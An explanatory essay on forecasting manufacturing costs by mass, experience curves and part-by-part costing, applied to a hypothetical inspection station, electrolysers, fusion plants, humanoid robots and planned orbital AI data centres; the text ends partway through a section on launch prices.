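Much of an AI rack's mass is ordinary hardware, including its steel frame, copper power bars, cables, cooling plates and power supplies. Mass predicts the cost of many of these parts reasonably well, since a heavier heat sink or cable of the same type contains more copper. If the shape and production method stay the same, a recent cost per kilogram for a similar enclosure or heat sink is a sensible starting point for an estimate.

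Cost per kilogram may work for large transformers, which are mostly copper and steel, but cost per watt may be more useful for a server's power supply, which also contains chips. Both measures need testing, because RAND found that cost per pound gave a narrower range than cost per watt for satellite power subsystems.

The heavy parts make up little of an AI rack's total cost. If 1,500 kg of the VR200's 1,900 kg were such parts, at an average of $40 per kilogram (the 1,500 kg and $40 are invented figures), they would cost $60,000, less than 1% of the rack's price. If their true cost were twice that, the estimated total would be off by less than 1%. Doubling the cost of memory would change the total by about 25%.

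In a washing machine, steel, the motor and other mechanical parts make up much more of the cost, so mass is a more useful guide to cost, at least when comparing similar machines. It can still mislead, because many front-loading machines contain a concrete block to stop them shaking, which adds a lot of mass for little money.

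## Costing a product part by part

Part-by-part costing replaces a single cost figure for the whole product with a short list of parts. Each part gets a suitable cost driver, a cost per unit of that driver, and its own forecast of how the cost will fall. For an AI rack, a forecaster might price the steel by the kilogram and the memory by the gigabyte.

### A driver for each part

| Part | Cost driver | Common mistake |
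|---|---|---|
| Frame, housing and other structure | Mass | Using a cost per kilogram from another material or process |
| Power equipment | Watts | Confusing peak power with continuous power |
| Chips | Area and yield, or gigabytes for memory | Using a price from a shortage |
| Joints and bearings | Number and precision | Averaging a few very precise joints with many ordinary ones |
| Assembly and testing | Hours of labour | Using hours from the first few units |

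For each part, the forecaster also needs a learning rate, a floor below which the cost can't fall, and the number manufacturers have already made. The learning rate applies to each doubling of cumulative production, and some parts are much harder to double than others. *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy* (Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan, 2009) gives the example of wind turbines. Building more turbines adds almost nothing to the total amount of steel ever made, so it won't make the steel cheaper. Lightweight rotor blades have a much shorter production history and more room to improve.

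Different products can also share a part. Battery cars and fuel-cell cars both use batteries and electric motors, as Ouassou and colleagues point out, so a forecast for either should count the batteries and motors made for both.

The cost of each part is then

floor + (today's cost − floor) × (growth in that part's cumulative output)^(−b)

and the forecast is the sum over all the parts.

### One machine, three forecasts

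Suppose a firm makes an inspection station that fruit packers bolt over a conveyor belt to photograph the fruit and flag the bad pieces (every number in this example is invented). The firm has made 1,000 stations, and one more costs it $10,000:

- The steel frame weighs 100 kg and costs $20 per kilogram, or $2,000. Half of that is the price of the steel, which stays the same. The other half is cutting and welding, which gets 10% cheaper with each doubling of the firm's output.
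- The vision unit, which contains the cameras and chips, costs $4,000 and weighs almost nothing. The supplier has made 10 million of them, and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of the supplier's output.
- Assembly and calibration take 80 hours at $50 an hour, or $4,000. Ten of those hours are a final test that the firm can't shorten. The other 70 fall by 20% with each doubling of the firm's output.

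The firm is planning a new model with a 60 kg frame and two vision units. The new model will take the same time to assemble as the current one. The firm wants to know what a station will cost once it has made 32,000 in total, five doublings from now. The supplier expects its output to double once in that time, to 20 million.

At the present model's $100 per kilogram, the new station should cost $6,000.

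The firm's records lead to a different estimate. As its output grew from 125 stations to 1,000, the cost of a station fell from about $17,500 to $10,000, or 17% per doubling. Five more doublings at that rate would bring the cost down to about $3,900.

Costing each part separately gives about $9,000.

| | Present model, 1,000 made | New model, 1,000 made | New model, 32,000 made |
|---|---|---|---|
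| Frame | $2,000 | $1,200 | $954 |
| Vision units | $4,000 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| Assembly and calibration | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,647 |
| Total | $10,000 | $13,200 | $9,001 |

The example assumes that the part-by-part forecast's learning rates are correct, so that forecast is necessarily right. Comparing it with the other two forecasts still helps explain why they are so low.

The mass-based forecast underestimates the cost of the design change. Taking 40 kg off the frame saves $800, but the forecast, at $100 per kilogram, shows a saving of $4,000. The second vision unit adds $4,000 to the cost and almost nothing to the mass. The new model would therefore cost $13,200 at launch, more than twice the forecast. By the 32,000th station the forecast is only a third too low, because it also leaves out the savings from experience, and that error partly offsets the first.

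The experience curve also does not account for the design change. Starting the curve from the new model's launch cost of $13,200 raises the forecast from $3,900 to $5,200, but this is still $3,800 too low. The vision units account for about $3,250 of that gap. They became cheaper quickly in the past because the supplier's output was doubling as often as the firm's, but from now on the supplier's output will double only once while the firm's doubles five times. Most of the remaining gap comes from the steel in the frame.

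A forecaster might also combine the two shortcuts by reducing the $6,000 by 17% for each doubling. That gives about $2,400, roughly a quarter of the part-by-part figure.

### Why the overall learning rate falls

The station's learning rate was 17% in the past, but it averages about 7% over the next five doublings of the firm's output and 5% over the five after that. During the first five, assembly gets about 16% cheaper with each doubling, while the frame and the vision units each get only about 4% cheaper. The frame and vision units therefore grow from 70% of the new model's cost at launch to 82% after five doublings and 87% after ten, which moves the station's overall learning rate towards theirs.

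A part can therefore slow the fall in a product's cost even if its learning rate is high. The vision unit has a learning rate of 20%, but its supplier has already made so many that each further doubling of cumulative production takes a long time.

This slowdown can be hard to see even in a long record. Ferioli and colleagues calculated the cost of an imaginary product in which 60% of the initial cost fell by 19% with each doubling of output and the other 40% stayed fixed. Over a thousandfold increase in output, a single curve with a learning rate of 7% fitted the results well (R-squared of 0.95).

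They then fitted the same formula to real gas turbine prices. A single curve, with the whole cost falling by 13% per doubling of output, had an R-squared of 0.95. A two-part curve, with 80% of the initial cost falling by 24% per doubling and the other 20% fixed, had an R-squared of 0.97. If both curves start at $100, both reach about $25 after a thousandfold increase in output. After another thousandfold increase, the single curve falls to $6 and the two-part curve to $20.

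The two-part curve's slightly better fit is weak evidence for it, because the curve has an extra adjustable number. Ferioli and colleagues also chose the 80% share to match the prices, without checking what a gas turbine is made of. Their result still shows that two curves can both fit all the past data and later differ by a factor of three.

Böhm and colleagues, as summarised by Ouassou and colleagues, applied learning rates to the actual parts of electrolysers. In one type of cell, metal plates made up 51% of the initial cost and had a learning rate of 18%. Their share would fall to 24% once manufacturers had made 1,000 times as many cells. This implies that the rest of the cell gets only about 8% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production.

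Some energy models reduce the learning rate as a technology matures, but the modeller has to decide when and by how much. In a part-by-part forecast, the overall rate falls without any such assumption, though the forecaster still has to estimate each part's rate accurately.

A forecaster shouldn't apply the learning rate of a product's best-known part to the whole product. For solar power, studies reviewed by Ouassou and colleagues give an average learning rate of 23% for panels, and 11% to 15% worldwide for the rest of the system. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* notes that panels now make up a much smaller share of the total cost than they once did, so using their rate for whole systems is likely to give wrong forecasts.

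Sometimes a part whose cost falls slowly makes up so much of the total that savings from learning elsewhere don't show. Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Component-learning for energy technologies*, found that hydrogen plants had become cheaper to build, but this had not visibly lowered the cost of producing hydrogen. Most of that cost is for natural gas, coal or electricity.

### Water electrolysers

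Atouife and Jenkins apply the method to plants that make hydrogen from water. They divide the cost of a plant into three parts:

- the stack, which splits the water and comes from a factory;
- the supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks;
- engineering, permits and construction.

Supporting equipment and construction make up most of the cost. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 20% for stacks and 10% for the other two parts, and test rates five percentage points higher and lower. They then keep the rates fixed and vary whose production experience they count.

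For stacks, they compare a single learning curve for all types with separate curves for the two main types, alkaline and PEM (which uses a polymer membrane). A third version has separate curves for Chinese and Western makers of each type. They assume that world capacity reaches 60 to 140 gigawatts, divided equally among these four groups.

The single curve starts from 24 gigawatts, so capacity doubles only one to three times, and a PEM stack that now costs $600 per kilowatt would cost roughly $340 to $450. PEM's own curve starts from 1 gigawatt, so capacity doubles five or six times, and the same stack would cost about $150 to $200. Western PEM stacks stay more expensive than Western alkaline stacks on the single curve, but eventually become cheaper if each type has its own curve.

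The difference is larger for more ambitious targets. Cutting the cost of a Western PEM stack to $100 per kilowatt takes 287 gigawatts and $41 billion with separate curves, but 6,180 gigawatts and over $890 billion with the single curve.

For supporting equipment and construction, Atouife and Jenkins compare learning within each region with learning shared worldwide. In a hybrid version, equipment makers learn from the whole world and builders only from their own region. Under a 2030 forecast that gives the United States 10 of the world's 98 gigawatts, the choice of learning assumption changes the American cost by about $215 per kilowatt. It makes almost no difference in China, where these costs are already low.

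If learning were only local, the United States would need about 54 gigawatts of its own plants, more than five times the forecast for 2030, to bring these costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt. With worldwide learning, the global total would have to reach 189 gigawatts, but other countries could build most of it.

Together, the choices about stacks and the other two parts can change the forecast cost of making hydrogen by electrolysis in the United States by about 75 cents per kilogram, for a plant that runs at half its capacity. Hydrogen made from natural gas often costs about $1 per kilogram there, so how a forecaster counts experience could determine whether electrolysis looks competitive.

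Atouife and Jenkins show how much a cost forecast depends on assigning experience to the right parts. They don't forecast the cost of a whole plant with a single curve, so their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a forecaster gains by dividing up the plant.

### Fusion power plants

No commercial fusion plant exists, so designers have no total cost to extrapolate from. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbered list of cost accounts for every design. Account 22.1.3 always covers the plant's most distinctive equipment, which is magnets, lasers, or capacitor banks that release energy in pulses, depending on the design. Power supplies go in account 22.1.7.

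Each item has its own pricing unit, such as dollars per kilogram, metre, watt or joule. For example, the material cost of a radiation shield is the shield's volume times the material's density times its price per kilogram.

Woodruff and colleagues apply learning only to accounts where a factory could plausibly repeat the work, such as magnet modules, laser modules and capacitor banks. They represent the uncertain cost of an item as

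cost = baseline cost × materials factor × maturity factor × learning factor

Each factor is a range of possible values instead of a single number. The range for maturity is wide for a technology that exists only on paper and narrow for one already on sale. For learning, the program draws many random samples from past data on cost and output and fits an experience curve to each. The range is the spread of the resulting learning rates.

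A computer then picks one value from each range, multiplies the baseline cost by these values, and repeats this thousands of times. If magnets have a baseline cost of $100 million (an invented figure), one draw might give 1.2 for materials, 1.3 for maturity and 0.7 for learning, which makes the cost about $109 million. All the draws together give a range of costs for the magnets, and adding up the accounts in each draw gives a range for the whole plant.

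This method shows which account contributes most of the uncertainty. But the range for the learning rate reflects only the scatter in the data used. If those data come from a product whose cost falls faster with production experience than the cost of fusion magnets will, the range can be narrow and still miss the true rate. Woodruff and colleagues also recommend separately modeling how fast companies could realistically build plants, because learning depends on actual production.

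### More numbers, more ways to be wrong

The single experience curve for the fruit station needs only a starting cost, a learning rate and a forecast of output, while the part-by-part version needs ten numbers. An optimist could raise each learning rate by five percentage points, assume the supplier's output doubles twice instead of once, and take 10% off each starting cost. None of these changes looks unreasonable, but together they cut the forecast from $9,000 to about $6,000.

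Errors like these are unlikely to cancel out. Ouassou and colleagues warn that learning rates are often correlated, and a forecaster who wants the product to be cheap will tend to make every error in the same direction.

Good data on parts are also scarce. Ouassou and colleagues describe one study that used fuel-cell learning rates for two types of electrolyser because there was too little data on the electrolysers themselves. They also cite a 23% learning rate for installing offshore wind turbines, which was based on just two projects. A long list of parts can make an estimate based on such data look more precise than it is. Under the industry classification that Woodruff and colleagues plan to adopt, the 80% range for an early screening estimate runs from 30–50% below the forecast to 30–100% above it.

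Some costs don't belong to any one part. NCSX, an American fusion experiment, was cancelled after its cost rose far above early estimates that outside reviewers had accepted. According to Woodruff and colleagues, later analyses found that planners had badly underestimated how hard the new components would be to make and how much rework and checking they would need.

A forecaster can look for missing integration costs by applying the method to a finished product. If the parts of the present fruit station added up to $8,500 but the firm's accounts showed a total cost of $10,000, the list would be missing $1,500 of work, which the forecast for the new model should include. For a product with no predecessor, some planners add an allowance based on how far similar projects exceeded their budgets. Britain's fusion programme uses fission plants, space missions and large scientific facilities as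 its comparisons, although nobody knows how well their overruns predict those of a fusion plant.

Parts can also improve one another. In wind power data that Ferioli and colleagues examined, the average learning rate was 7% for making turbines, 9% for turbines including installation, and 13% for the electricity they generated. A better blade may cost more to make but produce cheaper electricity. A forecast that treats each part separately would include the extra cost but could leave out the cheaper electricity.

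### When a single curve works better

A single curve for total cost includes the costs of integration and interactions between parts, because they are in the past data. It tends to work well if the design is stable, the record is long and the forecast covers only a few doublings of cumulative production.

Ferioli and colleagues tested this on wind power, using costs and learning rates published in the 1990s to forecast the costs of 2004. World capacity grew from 5 to 47 gigawatts in between, just over three doublings. The forecast for installed turbines was €1,160 per kilowatt, and the actual cost was €900 to €1,100. The forecast for electricity was 4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the actual cost was 5 to 6 cents. Exchange rates and assumptions about wind speed could have caused errors this large, so more detail about the turbine's parts might not have improved the forecasts.

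Ferioli and colleagues also cite a 1963 study by the economist Armen Alchian, who used data from the first year or so of production of various military airframes to forecast the labour needed for later airframes. The forecasts covered 2.7 doublings on average, and the average error was about 22%.

If the firm starts from the right launch cost and extends its old 17% curve, its forecast for the fruit station is 9% too low after one doubling, 18% after two and 27% after three. For the first two doublings, this error from treating the station as a single product is smaller than the error Alchian found in ordinary use. A part-by-part forecast with badly chosen learning rates could easily be less accurate. After five doublings, the single-curve forecast is 42% too low, and even rough estimates for each part would probably be more accurate.

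Pricing the parts is the better way to estimate the new model's launch cost, because the old curve contains no information about a second vision unit. The forecaster can then use the old curve to project costs over the first doubling or two, as long as the suppliers' output keeps growing about as fast as the firm's.

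## Testing a cost forecast for humanoid robots

The cost of humanoid robots is hard to forecast from production experience, because their production record is short, or from mass, because they contain a lot of electronics and precision parts. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), the writer Benjamin Todd used both methods to estimate what a robot might eventually cost, as part of investigating how quickly robots could join the workforce once they can do many physical jobs. Todd offered the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, so a forecast of $2,000 would count as a success if the true cost were $5,000.

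| Step | Effect | Cost per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot in early 2025 | | $100,000 |
| Production rises a thousandfold, at a 20% learning rate | ÷ 10 | $10,000 |
| A robot uses about 10% of a car's materials | ÷ 10 | $1,000 |
| Parts for fine motor control may stay hard to make | × 2 | $2,000 |

A $2,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost 8 cents an hour in hardware.

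### The starting cost

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also uses $100,000, from a production cost range of about $30,000 to $150,000. Some robots were already priced below $100,000. *Humanoid Robot Price Break* gives $59,000 for the American Figure 02 in early 2025, and the Chinese company Unitree launched the mid-sized G1 in 2024 for 99,000 yuan (about $14,000).

Unitree listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026, and its disclosures show how much a robot's price can differ from its cost. The average prices below come from *宇树科技R1人形机器人降价* (中国基金报, 2026), the gross margins from *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026), and the shipments from *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (陈, 2026). The unit cost is the price minus the gross margin, converted at 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

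| Year | Humanoids shipped | Average price | Gross margin | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | $86,000 | 88% | $10,600 |
| 2024 | 537 | $37,700 | 69% | $11,600 |
| 2025 | 5,511 | $24,100 | 63% | $8,900 |

The price fell 72% in two years, but the unit cost fell only 16%. A forecaster who treated the 2023 price as the unit cost and expected it to fall tenfold would have predicted $8,600, not far below what Unitree was already spending per robot.

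corematter's *The Involuted Biped*, an analysis of Unitree's filings, reports that the cost of parts fell by two-thirds in two years. That matches the fall in list price between Unitree's full-size H1 ($90,000) and its successor, the H2 ($29,900), but the company's average unit cost fell much less.

Prices fell by about 13% with each doubling of cumulative shipments, and costs fell by about 2%. Neither rate is a good guide to learning, because the 2023 figures cover only a handful of robots and Unitree's main product then changed from the H1 to the smaller G1. Between 2024 and 2025 the cost fell by about 7% per doubling, but the change of model affects that figure too.

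Makers with lower volumes and more expensive suppliers may spend $100,000 to build a robot, but for Unitree, most of the difference between $100,000 and $10,000 was margin.

### Annual output and the learning rate

Todd starts from about 10,000 robots a year and counts a thousandfold rise in production as ten doublings. Wright's law uses cumulative production, so this calculation treats annual output as if it were cumulative.

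The substitution causes little error if output grows steadily. Suppose makers are producing 10,000 robots a year, have built 20,000 in total, and then double output every year. After ten years they will be making about 10 million a year and will have built about 20 million, a thousandfold rise in both. If a crash programme raised output to 10 million in a single year, the total would rise only 500-fold, and the robot would cost about $13,500 instead of $10,700. If makers reached 10 million gradually and then held output there for five years, the cost would fall to about $7,200.

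The learning rate matters far more. Todd took 20% from solar power and noted that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%.

| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings | After the last two steps | Per kilogram, for an 80 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | $12,000 | $150 |
| 10% | $34,900 | $7,000 | $87 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $2,100 | $27 |
| 30% | $2,800 | $560 | $7 |
| 40% | $600 | $120 | $1.50 |

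At a learning rate of 10%, the robot costs more than three times as much as at 20%. At 30%, it costs about a quarter as much as at 20%. At 40%, a finished robot would cost about as much per kilogram as steel from Nucor's mills, which is absurd. Even if the average learning rate were right, forecast errors for a product with so little history would range widely.

### Using a car's mass

Todd gives a robot's mass as 80 kg and a car's as 1,500 kg. The robot therefore has about 5.3% of the car's mass, so the 10% figure is cautious. Using 5.3% instead would give a final cost of about $1,070.

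The larger problem is that the forecast counts the saving from a robot's small mass twice. The experience curve started from the cost of a robot, which already reflected that small mass. The percentage then reduces the forecast from $10,000 to $1,000, even though the robot loses no material between those two steps.

The comparison with cars makes more sense as an estimate separate from the curve's. If a car costs $10,000 to make and a robot needs a tenth of the material, the robot should cost $1,000, assuming both cost the same per kilogram. The two estimates are easy to confuse because the curve's estimate, $10,000, is also about the cost of making a car.

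Todd says only that robots could "eventually" become another ten times cheaper, so this further drop might come from production growing beyond the thousandfold rise. If so, the learning curve can account for it without reference to cars. Todd thinks demand could reach a billion robots a year, which is 16.6 doublings from 10,000. At a 20% learning rate, the cost would then be about $2,500. The final figure is therefore consistent with the curve, but at a hundred times the output given in the calculation.

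A robot may never cost as little per kilogram as a car. Readers who replied to the estimate objected that a robot has far more motors and joints for its mass, so each kilogram needs more machining. The estimate's last step doubles the cost to allow for this. At $2,000, an 80 kg robot would cost $25 per kilogram, nearly four times the $6.70 per kilogram for a 1,500 kg car that costs $10,000. Unitree's robots still cost roughly ten times the forecast $25 per kilogram to make, if a typical one weighs about 35 kg.

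### What the parts cost

The consultancy McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* breaks down the cost of a humanoid's parts.

| Parts | Share of parts cost |
|---|---|
| Actuators (powered joints) | 40–60% |
| Sensors | 10–20% |
| Computing and control | 10–15% |
| Structure | 5–10% |
| Battery | 5–10% |

The structure is the part whose cost follows its mass most closely, but it accounts for at most a tenth of the robot's cost.

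Estimates of the total cost vary widely. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the parts of a G1 at $8,976. According to *海外机构：宇树在重走比亚迪和大疆的路* (江, 2026), this figure is for an advanced research version with 29 joints. The consultancy Bain estimates $40,000 to $50,000 for humanoids in general, according to *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* (Qian, 2025). McKinsey estimates $30,000 to $150,000. That range may be out of date, because it matches Goldman Sachs' 2024 estimate of manufacturing cost, which *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026) warns against using for 2026.

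The G1 figure also covers only parts. Materials make up about 80% of the unit cost of Unitree's humanoids, according to corematter. By that ratio, the research version costs about $11,200 to make. At its price of $27,300, the margin would be 59% instead of the 67% that Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate.

Much of the difference between the G1 and more expensive robots is in the joints. Most joints contain a motor and a reducer, a gearbox that lowers the motor's speed to increase its turning force. Many makers use strain-wave reducers, which are compact and precise but take about 13 manufacturing steps. Unitree uses a larger motor with a simple planetary gearbox, which Knuhtsen and colleagues say can be up to 80% cheaper. The motor has to work harder, and the first G1s often overheated. This saving came from a design choice, so an experience curve for strain-wave reducers wouldn't have predicted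 it.

Cost also depends on where a robot is built. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, a difference that a forecast based on mass alone would miss.

The low estimate for the G1 is less impressive if the robot needs to handle things. corematter reports that Unitree sells dexterous hands separately and pays about $2,200 for each one it buys. A pair therefore costs more than twice as much as Todd's entire robot, for which he allowed $1,000 for fine motor control. According to McKinsey, Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), gives roughly 50 for each hand.

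Two other expensive parts are planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push, and force sensors that measure loads in six directions. Bain says they make up about 40% of production cost and expects their prices to fall by 70% to 80% as more companies make them. Few companies make either part now, so their prices have more room to fall than those of cameras or batteries.

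A thousandfold increase in robot production would require a smaller increase in the production of parts that already have other uses. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six. At 10 million robots a year, reducer output would have to rise about 21-fold, or 4.4 doublings. With a 20% learning rate, reducers would become about 62% cheaper, compared with 89% if their output rose a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. The world already makes 7 billion cameras a year, so demand from robots would hardly affect what cameras cost.

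Bain's forecast is consistent with slower learning overall. Bain expects the cost of parts to fall to between $10,000 and $20,000 by 2035, when it forecasts sales of 6 million robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Annual output would therefore double about 8.6 times while the cost fell by 60% to 70%, which implies a learning rate of 10% to 13%.

### How many robots suppliers could equip

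Denain and Rivière asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

They compared the world's output of each component with the number in a typical robot. Reducers would run out first:

| Component | World output per year | Number per robot | Robots per year |
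|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | about 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The 12 strain-wave reducers per robot follow from the other two figures. These ceilings assume that robot makers get the entire supply, although other industries also need reducers, and that the typical robot has fairly simple hands. If most makers adopted hands like Tesla's, each robot could need three times as many reducers, which would cut the ceiling to about 170,000 robots.

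Half a million robots a year is 50 times Todd's starting output, so at a 20% learning rate each robot would cost about $28,000. The thousandfold rise would require 20 times as many reducers as the world makes now, and a shortage could push prices up, as it did for memory chips.

Manufacturers can build more capacity. Making reducers requires micrometre accuracy but no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think a surge in demand could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase. If that surge came at the end of 2027, they expect manufacturers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Todd's thousandfold rise is at the top of the plausible range.

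A billion robots a year is much further away. Todd estimated, again by comparing masses, that converted car factories could make that many, perhaps within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total mass of about 135 billion kg. If factories could use half of that capacity to make 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year.

An estimate based on factory space is very different. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory makes about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, based on a reduced version of one American company's target, while car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot. At those rates, a converted car factory would make about as many robots as it had made cars, and converting all car factories would yield about 80 million robots a year. One factory's target is weak evidence, but it suggests that the work of assembling a robot doesn't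 shrink in proportion to its mass.

### What buyers get for their money

The prices below date from June to August 2026. Gonzales gives the prices of the G1, NEO and H2, and corematter gives those of Bumi, a small robot from the Chinese company Noetix, and Digit, an American warehouse robot. 每日经济新闻's *宇树宣布大降价，开放现货销售！* (2026) gives the Chinese price and the mass of Unitree's R1. The other masses are approximate specifications.

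| Robot | Price | Mass | Price per kilogram | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | $1,400 | 12 kg | $120 | A small walking robot with limited mobility |
| Unitree R1 | $4,300 | 27 kg | $160 | Developers and schools |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | 35 kg | $390 | Mostly research, with hands sold separately |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | 30 kg | $670 | Homes, with remote human help for complex tasks |
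| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | 70 kg | $430 | A full-size body, with hands sold separately |
| Agility Digit | about $250,000 | 65 kg | $3,800 | Moving containers in warehouses |

The H2 and Digit have similar masses, but Digit costs eight times as much. Even Bumi costs more than four times as much per kilogram as the average new car in the US.

Digit's buyers also pay for safety features and software that works with a warehouse's systems. 陈 reports orders for about 1,000 of the next version, worth over $300 million, or about $300,000 each. The orders span several years, so the price may include services. UBTech's Walker S2, which works in Chinese car and electronics factories, costs about $110,000.

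Base prices can mislead for the cheaper robots as well. A version of the H2 that researchers can program costs about $68,900 from North American distributors, more than twice the base price.

For at least one job, the cheaper G1 may be nearly as useful as the more expensive Digit. In a demonstration, Digit moved 66 containers an hour from mobile robots to a conveyor. Companies using G1s for similar work told Knuhtsen and colleagues that they achieve about the same rate with loads of 2 to 4 kg. The G1 works for 10 to 15 minutes, then cools down for 5 to 10. People still control most of these robots remotely.

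If a $27,300 G1 works two eight-hour shifts a day for two years, its purchase price comes to $2.34 an hour. But the robot is working for only half to two-thirds of that time, which raises the figure to between $3.50 and $4.70 per working hour. That is about 50 times Todd's 8 cents, because the robot costs more, lasts for less time and spends much of the day cooling down. Repairs and the operator's pay are extra, but Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that the total is still below the $30 an hour a human worker costs.

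### What low-cost Chinese robots show

The cost of these machines arguably supports Todd's forecast. Unitree's average humanoid already costs less to make than the $10,000 that Todd forecast after ten doublings, and the company had shipped only about 6,000 by the end of 2025. Bumi sells for less than the forecast's final figure of $2,000.

The robots also improved as they became cheaper. An early G1 could carry 2 to 3 kg with its arms bent for two or three minutes. The current one can carry 5 kg for 10 to 15 minutes.

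The cost record for Unitree's four-legged robots is longer. Their unit cost fell from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, according to 虎嗅's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了？* (2026). That is a 46% fall, although the mix of models may also have changed.

Better software could make cheap robot bodies more useful without adding much to the cost of each robot. Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Todd's forecast assumes this progress will continue.

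The objection is that most of these robots can't do the work the forecast is about. Todd meant robots that can truly substitute for human workers. Industrial tasks such as carrying, assembling and inspecting bring in only about 3% to 4% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, by corematter's estimate. Research and education bring in almost three-quarters. 宇树科技's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), Unitree's listing notice, says the company had not yet used its own general-purpose AI models at scale in its robots.

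A robot that can replace a worker may need better hands, more force sensors and joints that don't overheat, all of which raise its cost. Humanoids built for industrial work do have higher prices than others, but these prices are weak evidence about future costs because Agility shipped only about 150 robots in 2025 and its prices may include large margins or development costs.

Unitree's price cuts came mostly out of margin, so they don't show that the company is learning quickly. China had more than 200 registered humanoid makers by November 2025, and the listing notice warns that competition could force prices down further. Unitree's low costs also depend partly on Chinese suppliers, so a factory elsewhere might not match them at the same output.

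The Chinese evidence supports Todd's view that robot bodies can become cheap, and suggests that a simple one can easily be made for $10,000. It does not support the further tenfold fall based on a car's materials. Unitree's unit cost was $8,900 in 2025, with 6,000 shipments. From that starting point, experience alone would bring the cost down to $2,000 after about 620,000 robots at a 20% learning rate, or about 110 million at 10%. These estimates exclude the cost of hands.

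## Testing a cost forecast for data centres in orbit

Several companies plan to put AI data centres on satellites, mainly for the solar power. In the right orbit, a panel gets almost constant sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX plans to start launching computing satellites as early as 2028. Nobody has built a large data centre in orbit yet, so forecasters have to estimate the cost from other products.

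Mass is a good cost driver for launch, because each kilogram uses some of a rocket's limited capacity, which someone has paid for. It is a poor driver for the computers, because most of their cost is in the chips. Removing 500 kg of steel from NVIDIA's 1,900 kg VR200 rack would cut its launch cost by 26% but barely change its purchase price. The rest of the satellite is harder to classify. A bigger solar array weighs more and costs more, but a better one may weigh less.

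### What a launch costs

SpaceX launches most of the world's payload. Harper (2026), in *The $200/kg Threshold*, gives its list prices as of September 2026.

| Service | Price | Payload | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, whole rocket | $69.75 million | 22,000 kg | $3,170 |
| Falcon Heavy, whole rocket | $97 million | 63,800 kg | $1,520 |
| Shared flight, smallest booking | $350,000 | 50 kg | $7,000 |

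The first two figures assume that the customer fills the rocket to its maximum mass. Each kilogram costs more if the payload fills the available space before reaching that mass or needs a higher orbit, as many do.

A launch costs SpaceX less than it charges customers. Asianet Newsable reports an analyst's estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram for a reused Falcon 9, and Bain & Company puts the cost at about $600. SpaceX pays only the cost when it launches its own satellites. Live in the Future points out that the company books no revenue for launching its Starlink communications satellites and instead adds the launch cost to their value. SpaceX would therefore pay less to launch a data centre than Google would on the same rocket.

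All the forecasts of cheap orbital computing depend on Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, with two stages that are both meant to be reused many times. SatNews' *Projected Starship Cost Collapse Redefines Low Earth Orbit Infrastructure Economics* (2026) reports a bank's projection that launching on Starship will cost about $100 per kilogram.

Forethought shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose a Starship costs $90 million to build ($60 million for the booster and $30 million for the upper stage) and $5 million per flight to operate. If each stage flies ten times, hardware adds $9 million per flight, so carrying 150 tonnes costs $93 per kilogram. If each stage flies 25 times and operations get slightly cheaper, the cost falls to $51 per kilogram. A Starship that flew only once would cost about $475 per kilogram, even with a larger payload.

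These are costs to SpaceX, and they assume full payloads. By early September 2026 Starship had made 13 test flights, but SpaceX had not yet shown that it could routinely deliver payloads and reuse both stages. SpaceX warns investors in its share prospectus that its orbital computing plans depend on Starship's success, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

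### Google's experience curve for launch prices

Google researchers used an experience curve instead. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) compared SpaceX's prices with the total mass it had launched. The price fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram for the small Falcon 1 to about $1,800 for Falcon Heavy, by which time SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. This gave a learning rate of about 20%.

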